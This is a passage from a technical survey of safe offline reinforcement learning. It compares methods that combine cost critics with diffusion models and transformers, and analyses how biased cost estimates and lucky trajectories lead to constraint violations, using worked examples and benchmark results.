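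If the environment is deterministic, BCRL updates the budget as TREBI does, by subtracting the cost and dividing by $\gamma$. Chance makes this fail. Ignoring discounting, suppose a car has a budget of 10 and crosses a junction that leads, with equal probability, to a clear road with no further cost or to traffic with an unavoidable cost of 20. The expected cost is 10, so the crossing is allowed. If the car meets traffic, however, its budget is still 10 and no action qualifies. BCRL instead uses

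$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which gives the car a budget of 20 in traffic and 0 on the clear road. The average is still 10. The paper proves that any policy restricted to allowed actions then keeps the limit in expectation, provided that some policy can. But half the cars in this example incur a cost of 20, so the guarantee would not satisfy anyone who considers a single violation unacceptable.

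BCRL trains in three stages. It first learns the lowest achievable cost, ignoring reward. It then pairs each recorded step with random budgets large enough to allow that step, so it discards no data. Finally, an ordinary offline learner maximises reward with the budget as an extra input. The method uses no multiplier or generative model, and its average cost stayed within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. It does not explicitly block forbidden actions at deployment, relying instead on the learner to imitate the allowed ones.

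The method depends on its cost critic, so the paper tests the effect of a worse one. Stopping the critic's training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps led to slightly more violations, an effect the paper calls minor. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an undertrained critic differs from one whose data lack the relevant actions. A less reassuring test in the same paper varies how strongly the critic leans towards the lowest recorded costs, using three settings on eight tasks. No setting kept all eight within the limit, and on BallRun, switching from one setting to another raised normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.09.

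## The case for combining penalties with generative models

A generative model trained on reckless drivers will drive recklessly. A critic can distinguish careful driving from reckless driving, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that no recorded driver took. Some researchers therefore combine the two. The generative model keeps actions close to the data, where the critic is most accurate, and a penalty or critic selects which of those actions to take. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to avoid unfamiliar actions and a cost penalty to avoid familiar actions that are unsafe.

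A critic can also help with stitching, which means combining good parts of different runs. A transformer such as CDT learns from the reward and cost totals of whole runs, so it has no direct way to learn that one driver's handling of the straights would combine well with another's handling of the bends. A critic learns from single steps, so it can connect the two wherever both drivers passed through similar states.

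BCQ-Lag combined a generative model with a Lagrange multiplier in 2021, but it exceeded the safety limit on all five tasks in CDT's main experiment. The case for the newer methods therefore depends on how they combine the two. Some put the penalty in the training loss, while others change the policy update or the training data.

### A penalty in the training loss

Kushwaha and colleagues' method, Safe Diffusion Q-learning, trains a diffusion model that generates one action at a time. It minimises

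$$\mathcal{L}_d \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;Q_c(s,a)-\kappa)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the usual loss for predicting the noise added to recorded actions. The second term favours actions with high expected reward. The third charges $\lambda$ for each unit by which an action's predicted cost exceeds the limit. Since $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, this is a penalty method. With a limit of 10 and $\lambda = 2$, an action with a predicted cost of 13 adds 6 to the loss, and one with a predicted cost of 9 adds nothing.

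The formula compares the cost still to come with the full limit at every step, regardless of the cost so far. A car that has used 8 of its 10 units can take an action with a predicted cost of 9 without penalty, although its total would be 17.

On twelve DSRL tasks, the method's normalised cost never exceeded 0.45, and it earned the highest reward among safe methods on six. It did less well on some easy tasks, such as CarRun, where its reward was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for BC-Safe, which was also safe. Kushwaha and colleagues train two cost critics and use the larger estimate, so the method may have rejected some good actions as too costly. They do not test the penalty separately from the diffusion model.

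The policy's cost also has a proven bound, which gets tighter as $\lambda$ increases, but the bound includes a term for the difference between the starting states and the recorded states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most one unit of cost per step, the highest possible discounted cost is 100, yet that term is close to 200 if starting states look unlike later ones. The proof also assumes a limit on the critic's error for every possible action, including those that no driver took.

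### An adaptive penalty in a transformer

RCDT, the method in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds critics to CDT. Its loss is

$$-\sum_{\tau,t} W_\tau \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $o_t$ is the transformer's input, including the reward and cost targets. The weight $W_\tau$ makes the model imitate some trajectories more than others:

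$$W_\tau = \frac{e^{\,aR(\tau)}}{1+e^{-b\,(c_{\text{lim}}-C(\tau))}} .$$

Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and the reference cost $c_{\text{lim}}$ is 10. A run with a normalised reward of 0.8 and a cost of 16 gets a weight of 0.11, while one with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 4 gets 1.57. RCDT thus favours safe runs but still uses the others, which BC-Safe and B2R discard.

The coefficient $\lambda$ follows the ordinary dual update, with a reference level $\kappa$ in place of the limit. $\kappa$ stays fixed during training, but the user can later request a different limit through the cost token, so the paper describes $\lambda$ as an adaptive coefficient rather than an exact multiplier. The cost estimate also differs from the cost of a full episode, because RCDT averages the cost critic's predictions over recorded states from all parts of an episode. Ignoring discounting, a car that incurs 10 units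 of cost evenly over an episode has about 5 still to come on average. A reference level of 10 would then allow a total of about 20.

The paper tests RCDT on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, leaving out the four Button tasks. RCDT's cost, averaged over three limits, was within the limit on 29 tasks, and CDT's was on 23. RCDT's five failures include AntCircle, CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, the three tasks on which B2R failed. On CarCircle1 its normalised cost was 2.14, higher than CDT's 1.78. The penalty did not keep cost within the limit when high reward nearly always came with high cost in the data.

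An ablation on three of the velocity tasks removed parts of RCDT to measure what each contributes. On HopperVelocity, full RCDT had a reward of 0.80 and a normalised cost of 0.45. Removing the penalty raised the cost to 0.54, while removing the trajectory weights raised it to 0.78, and reward barely changed in either case. The paper calls the penalty essential for reducing cost, but on this task the weights reduced it more. Plain CDT had a lower cost than full RCDT on two of the three tasks, including HopperVelocity, where its cost was 0.22 but its reward was only 0.61. Since all these versions were within the cost limit, the ablation shows how the parts affect the balance between reward and cost, but not whether the penalty can make an unsafe transformer safe.

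Tests with degraded data are more relevant to that question. On HalfCheetahVelocity, after the 40% of runs with the highest reward were removed, CDT's normalised cost was 1.64 and RCDT's was 0.75. On HopperVelocity, when only the top and bottom fifths of the runs were kept, the costs were 1.50 and 0.86. These were the only two cases in which CDT exceeded the limit across all five velocity tasks and every level of degradation, and RCDT never exceeded it.

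### Critics in training and at deployment

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the critics twice, once to train a transformer and again to check its proposed actions. Their method, QPT, has a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} \;-\; \alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,\pi)\big] \;+\; \alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,\pi)\big].$$

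The first term is the squared difference between the model's actions and the recorded ones. The other two raise expected reward and lower expected cost. Each weight is a chosen constant divided by the average size of that critic's estimates:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\eta_1}{\mathbb{E}|Q_r|}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{\eta_2}{\mathbb{E}|Q_c|}.$$

If the reward estimates average 40, the cost estimates average 5 and both constants are 1, the weights are 0.025 and 0.2. One unit of cost then counts as much as eight units of reward, whatever the limit. In effect, this part of QPT is a fixed penalty of the kind multipliers were meant to replace. The cost limit enters through the transformer's cost token and through a check at deployment:

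1. Take the default reward target and add random noise to make 50 versions of it. Keep the same cost target for all of them.
2. Run the transformer on all 50 pairs of targets at once, which gives 50 candidate actions.
3. Discard every action whose predicted cost exceeds the cost-to-go.
4. Take the remaining action with the highest predicted reward, then update the targets as CDT does.

Suppose the car has 6 units of cost left. One candidate has a predicted reward of 40 and a predicted cost of 8, another has 35 and 5, and a third has 25 and 1. QPT discards the first and takes the second. The choice of reward target also matters less, because QPT uses the critics to choose among candidates generated from many targets. QPT's pseudocode doesn't specify what to do if every candidate fails the cost check.

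QPT also trains on CDT's relabelled trajectories. Hu and colleagues tested its parts separately on HopperVelocity and on harddense, a MetaDrive task with difficult roads and dense traffic. The table shows reward followed by normalised cost, at a cost limit of 10.

| Version | harddense | HopperVelocity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with cost token only | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 1.49 |
| With relabelling | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
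| Relabelling and reward critic | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
| Relabelling and cost critic | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Relabelling and both critics | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| Relabelling and check at deployment | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Everything except relabelling | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Full QPT | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.45 |

On HopperVelocity, the reward critic alone raised reward but brought cost almost to the limit, while the cost critic alone made the policy safe but left it with very little reward. Using both critics kept reward high and cost at about half the limit. Adding the check at deployment raised reward from 0.69 to 0.88 and slightly lowered cost, but the check made little difference on harddense. Hu and colleagues varied the number of candidates there from 1 to 100, and reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52.

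These results support the combination, but they come from only two tasks, which Hu and colleagues chose partly because QPT did much better than other methods on them. Every version with relabelling was already within the limit, so the ablation does not show how much the critics contribute on harder tasks. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks.

### Reconciling reward and safety in the policy update

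*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the paper published as *Don't Trade Off Safety*, introduces DRCORL, which adjusts the direction of each policy update so that no penalty weight has to be chosen. DRCORL also uses its diffusion model only in training. A diffusion policy needs at least ten denoising steps for each action, so DRCORL trains a much simpler policy that outputs a single bell curve over actions. A gradient from the diffusion model keeps this policy close to the recorded behaviour.

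DRCORL measures closeness by the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, which penalises actions that recorded drivers rarely took but hardly penalises leaving out some of their behaviour. Suppose half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A single bell curve fitted with the reverse KL divergence can cover just one side, while one fitted with the forward KL divergence would spread over both and put much of its probability on driving into the obstacle.

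This also answers much of Xu and colleagues' objection about data that are half reckless. A policy that always copies the careful half has a reverse KL divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The diffusion loss in Safe Diffusion Q-learning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce all the data, including the reckless half, so its cost penalty opposes its imitation term.

Each update starts by comparing the estimated cost with the limit. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 2 on each side, DRCORL only raises reward while estimated cost is at most 8, and only lowers cost once it reaches 12. In between, it calculates one gradient $g_r$ that raises reward and another $g_c$ that lowers cost. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, it averages them. Otherwise, it first removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

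$$\tilde g_r = g_r - \frac{p}{|g_c|^2}\,g_c, \qquad \tilde g_c = g_c - \frac{p}{|g_r|^2}\,g_r, \qquad g = \tfrac12\big(\tilde g_r + \tilde g_c\big),$$

where $p$ is the dot product of the two original gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

For example, let the two components of a gradient be changes in throttle and in steering into the bend. More throttle increases reward, so $g_r = (1, 0)$, while less throttle and more steering improve safety, so $g_c = (-1, 1)$. A plain average gives $(0, 0.5)$, which does not improve reward. The adjusted gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both objectives. But if the gradients are exactly opposite, both adjusted gradients are zero and the policy stops changing.

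The scheme still depends on an accurate cost estimate, because the estimate determines which rule applies. Guo and colleagues train several cost critics and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three critics output 8, 9 and 13, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. With a multiple of 1, the estimate is 12.2, so DRCORL only lowers cost. This makes the policy more cautious where the critics' estimates differ, but it does not help if they are all wrong in the same direction.

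In Guo and colleagues' main table, DRCORL was safe on all four velocity tasks at a limit of 10, with rewards from 0.68 to 0.88, while CDT exceeded the limit on all four. However, they used CDT's default settings. When Hu and colleagues tested CDT on the same tasks at the same limit, it was safe on all four and earned more reward than Guo and colleagues reported for DRCORL. The comparison with CDT is therefore weak evidence on whether diffusion regularisation is the better approach.

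### Generating better data for a multiplier method

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, leave the multiplier method unchanged and replace its data. They argue that regularisation, the pull towards recorded behaviour, does harm when that behaviour differs too much from the best safe policy. If most recorded drivers were fast and reckless, it makes the policy unsafe. If most were slow, the policy loses reward. Giving more weight to the good runs worked when the data covered every kind of behaviour, but did not work well when safe, rewarding runs were missing. OASIS generates new runs instead:

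1. Train a diffusion model on short stretches of recorded states, with each stretch's total reward and cost as inputs.
2. Train three further models on the recordings. One infers which action leads from one state to the next, and the others predict the reward and cost of a step.
3. Start from a recorded state and generate a new stretch, requesting a high reward and a cost that suits the limit.
4. Fill in the actions, rewards and costs with the models from step 2.
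5. Train BCQ-Lag on the generated data.

Yao and colleagues tested this on six Bullet tasks with few safe runs in the data, at a limit of 20. The table compares BCQ-Lag trained on the original data with the same method trained on the generated data. Reward is a fraction of the highest recorded total.

| Task | Original data, reward / cost | Generated data, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
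| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

With the new data, the same multiplier method went from unsafe on all six tasks to safe on average on all six. This is unusually direct evidence that the data, and not only the multiplier, caused its violations. On BallCircle and CarCircle, the method became safe with very little loss of reward, but on DroneRun it got almost no reward. The spread between training runs implies that at least one run exceeded the limit on each of CarCircle and DroneRun.

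The quality of the generator also matters. When Yao and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, BCQ-Lag was safe only on CarRun. The autoencoder produced similar data for different requested rewards and costs.

OASIS has a less visible risk because all its generated costs are predictions. If the cost model labels a step outside the lane as safe, BCQ-Lag trains on that label as if it had been recorded. The generated data may also include movements that a real car can't make. An offline learner normally stays near its data because the data are reliable, but staying near generated data can mean repeating the generator's mistakes.

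### Why a multiplier can destabilise a diffusion model

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a learned multiplier directly guides denoising. Its method, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion, is for online learning, where the agent can collect new episodes and correct its estimates.

They start from a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}/\beta}$, where

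$$\mathcal{L}(s,a,\lambda) = -Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,a)-\kappa\big)$$

and $\beta$ sets how random the policy is. Low values of $\mathcal{L}$ mark attractive actions, so one can picture $\mathcal{L}$ as a landscape in which denoising moves downhill. The critics are neural networks, and the landscape they produce is usually non-convex, with many separate valleys and ridges. Some of these are only errors in the critics. Changes in $\lambda$ also reshape the landscape during training, and a poor cost estimate can move $\lambda$ the wrong way. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a diffusion policy inherits the instability of multiplier methods and can even amplify it.

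Cheng and colleagues' argument does not contradict the strong duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues. The theorem concerns the best achievable rewards and costs over all policies, while the argument concerns how predicted reward and cost vary between actions in a single state. A problem can therefore have no duality gap and still be hard to solve by following critic gradients.

Their remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in constrained optimisation:

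$$\mathcal{L}_A = -Q_r + \frac{\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(Q_c-\kappa)\big)^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho}.$$

With an augmented Lagrangian, the marginal penalty on an action's predicted cost $Q_c$ is $\max(0,\, \lambda + \rho\,(Q_c - \kappa))$, where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. For $\lambda = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.2$ and a limit of 10, the marginal penalty is zero at a predicted cost of 7, 0.5 at 10, and 1.3 at 14. This resembles the proportional term in a PID multiplier, except that it depends on each action's predicted cost instead of the whole policy's. It also adds upward curvature near the limit, which makes the optimization landscape smoother there.

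Cheng and colleagues state that this leaves the optimal policy's action probabilities unchanged. But when the multiplier is above zero, the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians give the same penalty only for actions whose predicted cost equals the limit. In the example, the penalty for a predicted cost of 14 is 2 under the ordinary Lagrangian and 3.6 under the augmented one. A policy that assigns probability to several actions would therefore change.

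The analysis applies only partly to the offline methods. Safe Diffusion Q-learning and QPT use fixed penalty weights, so they avoid an oscillating multiplier, but they still follow the gradients of imperfect critics. RCDT has both problems. The augmented Lagrangian cannot correct a cost estimate that is too low, and an offline agent collects no new episodes that would reveal the error.

### Weaknesses carried over from each family

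Liu and colleagues proposed CDT partly to avoid errors in cost estimates. RCDT and QPT reintroduce a cost critic, which may underestimate cost. QPT makes this more likely because it trains its cost critics on a target that uses the smaller of two estimates. For example, if the cost limit is 10 and two critics estimate 8 and 12, QPT's target uses 8, while Safe Diffusion Q-learning would use 12.

Checking many candidates can make it more likely that the critic's errors let an unsafe one pass. Suppose all 50 candidates have a true cost of 12 when 10 units remain, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. Each candidate then has a 16% chance of passing, and if the errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly pass. In practice, similar actions have similar errors, and Hu and colleagues found no rise in cost with 100 candidates on harddense. But that test covered a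 single task, and they acknowledge that more candidates make QPT more vulnerable to biased critics.

From the generative side, the combinations inherit a dependence on what the data contain. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the gap between the outcome a user requests from a CDT-style transformer and the outcome it delivers. The bound is proportional to

$$\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)\,H^2,$$

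where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from deterministic behaviour, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha_F$ is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the recorded drivers achieve the requested pair of reward and cost. Requests that rarely occur in the data are therefore less reliable. As stated, the bound limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the request, although a similar argument would probably cover costs above it, which matter more for safety.

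No proof yet shows that adding critics removes this dependence. Hu and colleagues prove that QPT improves on the plain transformer, but they assume that the critics make the best actions more likely, which is most of what they needed to prove. Guo and colleagues bound DRCORL's cost by the recorded drivers' cost plus a term that grows as the policy moves away from the drivers' behavior. If those drivers averaged a cost of 40, the bound does not guarantee a cost below 10, however closely the policy follows them.

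## Can a policy's cost be estimated from recorded data?

Every method described so far needs a forecast of its policy's cost. Multiplier methods get the forecast from a cost critic, diffusion planners from a classifier or a conditioning input, and transformers from the total costs of recorded runs. Liu and colleagues argued in the CDT paper that cost critics are too inaccurate offline, and that this is a reason to give up multipliers. There is good evidence that critics are inaccurate, but generative models also make errors.

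### What a biased estimate does to the multiplier

If every reward estimate is wrong by the same amount, the best policy still ranks first. But the multiplier changes by the difference between the estimated cost and the limit, so any error in the cost estimate changes the update.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the multiplier's step size is 0.05, and the policy's true cost is 13, but the critic estimates 9. The multiplier then falls by 0.05 when it should rise by 0.15. If it starts at 0.3 and the estimate stays at 9, it reaches zero after six updates. The policy is then trained to maximize reward alone and stays unsafe.

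If the true cost is 7 but the estimate is 11, the multiplier rises by 0.05 when it should fall by 0.15. Training then reduces the policy's reward to correct a violation that does not exist. If no policy can achieve a cost below 7, the multiplier never stops rising.

A cost estimate that is wrong by the same amount for every policy has the same effect as enforcing the wrong limit. If the limit is 10, training can settle at a true cost of 14 when the critic is always 4 too low, or at 6 when it is always 4 too high. A designer who knew the error could adjust the limit to cancel it, but offline the error is unknown and changes with the policy.

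When a policy's true cost is close to the limit, a small estimation error can move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction. For example, if the limit is 10, the true cost is 10.1 and the estimate is 9.9, the multiplier decreases when it should increase.

### Why critics tend to underestimate cost

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors are more often on the unsafe side. Whenever the multiplier is above zero, training favours actions with a low estimated cost. Some of those actions really are cheap, and others look cheap because of an error. So even if the critic's errors average zero,

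$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \hat{Q}_c(s,a)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8.

The critic also trains on its own estimates for the next state, so the error accumulates. If each training target added an underestimate of 0.05, the total error at $\gamma = 0.99$ would approach $0.99 \times 0.05 / 0.01 \approx 5$, half the example limit.

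Wu and colleagues measured this effect in SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to a standard learner that reuses old data. During training they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged its discounted cost, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On two example tasks the critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) made a similar comparison over 1,000 episodes and found underestimation in both PID Lagrangian and CPO. CPO constrains each policy update directly instead of learning a multiplier in a separate loop, so the underestimation comes from the critic, and removing the multiplier would not correct it. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also name biased cost estimates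 as a cause of violations.

All three papers study agents that keep collecting data. Offline agents probably have larger errors, because their data come entirely from other policies and no new data can correct a mistake. But Liu and colleagues inferred the bias in offline critics from the policies' results rather than measuring it.

Those results show both excessive cost and excessive caution. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, CPQ had normalised costs of 9.66 and 12.51 on the two CarButton tasks. On all nine MetaDrive tasks its cost was at most 0.08, but its reward was below zero. CPQ has no multiplier for the limit, so errors in a multiplier cannot explain this pattern. It could come from a critic that underestimates cost on some tasks and overestimates it on others. CPQ also raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions by design, which may explain some of the excessive caution.

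### Thinner data and false labels

If missing data cause the errors, critics should be less accurate when trained on fewer recordings. Liu and colleagues tested this for the benchmark by training each method on different fractions of the trajectories. Most methods had lower costs when trained on more data. The amount of data noticeably affected the safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ, while CDT performed well even with sparse data.

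This supports the argument against critics, but more data did not solve the problem. With the full datasets, BCQ-Lag's normalised cost still averaged 3.11 on the Bullet tasks and 3.29 on SafetyGymnasium.

Which trajectories are missing also matters. In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range, so the remaining high-reward examples were mostly high-cost ones. On the Bullet tasks, this usually led to policies with high rewards and high costs. When they removed the high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead, costs tended to fall.

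Liu and colleagues also tested false labels by relabelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. Several methods did much worse. On SafetyGymnasium, for example, CPQ's reward fell and its cost rose. A critic trained on such data can fit every label closely and still be wrong. The published graphs show averages over whole suites, so they are better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size on any one task.

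### Diffusion planners can misjudge cost too

TREBI relies on cost estimates for plans that are still partly noise. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* found low and unstable Pearson correlations between such estimates and true total cost. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

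A low correlation is a more basic failure than the one in the argument about multipliers, because it makes even the ranking of plans by cost unreliable. By contrast, a classifier whose cost estimates are always 3 too low still has a correlation of 1 with the true cost, and its gradient still points towards lower-cost plans.

Noise explains part of the difficulty. Suppose one plan keeps the car at position 0.8, inside the lane, and another keeps it at 1.0, on the edge. At a noise level with $\bar\alpha_i = 0.01$, the model multiplies both positions by 0.1, so they differ by only 0.02. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.995. Averaging over a plan's 32 steps reduces that to about 0.18, which is still about nine times the difference. The plan becomes clearer later in denoising, but guidance then moves it less, because each shift is proportional to the remaining variance.

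If a plan has a true cost of 13 and the classifier predicts 9, TREBI applies only reward guidance. In the SDGD paper's comparison at a limit of 10, TREBI's normalised cost was 0.00 on PointCircle1 and 6.62 on PointCircle2, with almost the same reward on both. Mistimed cost guidance could explain the difference in cost, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

SDGD avoids the classifier by conditioning on each recorded trajectory's cost. These costs accurately record what happened, but a low cost may be due to luck.

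### Lucky trajectories

*GAS* (2026) defines a cost-to-go label as the cost a single trajectory incurred from a given point onward. A cost critic estimates the average cost over all the ways the trajectory could continue from that point. At the blind junction described earlier, half the drivers who went straight through met traffic, so their labels are either 0 or 20. With enough data from the junction, a critic's estimate for going straight through approaches 10.

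*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that a model that imitates runs with a given outcome can copy actions that reached it by luck. In its example, one action always earns a reward of 1, and two others are gambles. Of the runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds came from the certain action and a third from a winning gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, even with infinite data.

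The same calculation works for cost. Suppose half the drivers stop at the junction and incur no cost, and the other half go straight through and incur a cost of 20 half the time. Two-thirds of the zero-cost runs then come from drivers who stopped, and a third from drivers who went straight through and were lucky. A model that imitates the zero-cost runs goes straight through a third of the time, for an average cost of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 \times 20 \approx 3.3$. If the user also requests the higher reward of not stopping, the average cost rises to the 10 calculated earlier.

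This suggests that CDT should have more trouble when outcomes depend on chance, and that BC-Safe, which isn't conditioned on a high target reward, should have less. The benchmark scores fit this prediction. The table compares the mean of the task averages for the Goal, Button and Push tasks, which have random layouts, with the mean for the velocity tasks, which are largely deterministic.

| Method | Goal, Button and Push: mean cost | Tasks over the limit, of 12 | Velocity: mean cost | Tasks over the limit, of 5 |
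|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.18 | 9 | 0.41 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1.52 | 7 | 6.83 | 4 |
| CPQ | 3.63 | 9 | 1.14 | 2 |
| BC-Safe | 0.60 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

CDT was far safer than BCQ-Lag on the velocity tasks, but it exceeded the limit on more of the tasks with random layouts. The two groups of tasks also differ in the kind of robot and how directly speed causes cost, among other things, so chance may not explain the whole contrast.

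A critic's error comes largely from missing data, so it should shrink as the data cover more of what the policy does. The error from lucky labels comes from chance and remains however many runs there are, so it needs a different remedy.

### More cautious critics

A common remedy for underestimation, used in DRCORL, is to train several cost critics and take their mean plus $k$ standard deviations as the estimate. Wu and colleagues also do this, with critics that share data and design and differ only in their starting weights. With $k = 2$, the estimate was approximately an upper bound on the measured cost in their two example tasks, and the policies kept to the limit better. This is the best-supported remedy for critics, because Wu and colleagues checked the estimates against real episodes.

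The safety margin also reduces reward. With a limit of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and $k = 2$, the mean estimate can be at most 6. Wu and colleagues recover some of the lost reward by using an augmented Lagrangian to keep the policy from changing so much. The agent then collects more data near its current policy, so the critics' estimates differ less and the safety margin shrinks. An offline agent can't collect that data. Guo and colleagues, who use this kind of estimate offline, accept that it narrows the choice of policies.

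Keswani and colleagues take the larger of two hazard estimates and the smaller of two reward estimates. They also point out that the effect of an error depends on how the policy uses the critic. Many methods train the policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage and $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, overestimating $A$ by 2 multiplies the weight by 7.4, and overestimating it by 4 multiplies the weight by 55, so a few badly estimated actions can dominate training.

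Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of these updates depends exponentially on the advantage error. Their method follows the critic's gradient, and its variance grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. This limits the effect of random errors, but a critic that consistently underestimates the hazard of certain actions still biases the policy toward them.

Estimates from expectile regression, the asymmetric average that FISOR also uses, depend heavily on whether overestimates or underestimates get more weight. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a cost of 4 and half have a cost of 12. If overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, the estimate is 4.8. With the weights reversed, it is 11.2. Under a limit of 10, the state looks comfortably safe with the first weighting and unsafe with the second.

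The low estimate of a policy's cost rests on the assumption that the policy will pick the lower-cost actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses an asymmetric loss to discourage underestimates.

Another approach raises cost estimates directly. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic so that its average cost estimate for unfamiliar actions and recorded unsafe ones exceeds a set threshold. The usual training loss pulls estimates for familiar, safe actions back towards their recorded costs. The method then uses this critic with a Lagrangian constraint. Xu and colleagues had abandoned this combination in CPQ because the higher estimates spread to familiar actions. The method's success depends on not inflating estimates for the actions the policy should choose.

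Other methods change how training uses the estimates. O3SRL, by Chemingui and colleagues, leaves out the separate cost evaluation, but its bandit still relies on an estimated value. *Beyond Hard Constraints* trains its cost critics without regard to reward and extracts the policy with the reward critics alone. The paper calls this significantly more stable than standard Lagrangian methods. The cost critics still determine which actions the budget allows, so their errors can still affect the policy.

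These corrections help little if the recordings contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robot operators who stop a run whenever a collision is near. The last recorded state is still safe, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A critic trained on these data learns only from zero costs.

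Their method, PROCO, adds the missing information in four steps:

1. A large language model turns a written description of the safety rule into a cost function that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.
2. The designer checks this function on up to 100 unsafe recorded steps, if any exist, and asks for a revision if it misses one or marks too many or too few safe states as unsafe.
3. Several models of the environment, trained on the recordings, simulate what would happen next and generate unsafe examples.
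4. The hazard critic learns from both real and simulated steps, using the worst next state that the models predict.

PROCO reduced violations on SafetyGymnasium tasks when combined with several offline learners. But its environment models must predict what happens near a crash, where there are few or no recordings. Marking nearby states as unsafe helps because the simulation then reaches an unsafe state in fewer steps, so its errors have less time to build up.

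### Filtering out luck

Transformers need a way to give less weight to runs that did well by luck. CDT can discard rare runs or spread its relabelled targets over several good runs, but the DroneRun test described earlier is weak evidence that either method works.

Normalised cost with spreading was 0.78 at 0.1% false labels, 0.31 at 1% and 0.86 at 2%, so differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the labels. The filter also discarded some genuine trajectories. It can remove lucky trajectories only when they are rare, so it would not work at the blind junction, where half the drivers who went straight through were lucky.

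Liu and colleagues also suggest learning the probability of each transition and discarding the trajectories with the lowest overall probability. This would remove trajectories in which something unlikely happened along the way, but it would keep those that merely started with a clear path to the goal, because the calculation leaves out the probability of the starting state.

A critic can help here because it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. This is one argument for using critics to filter a transformer's proposed actions, as Hu and colleagues do in QPT, although the filter depends on the critics' accuracy.

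## Which methods keep the limit

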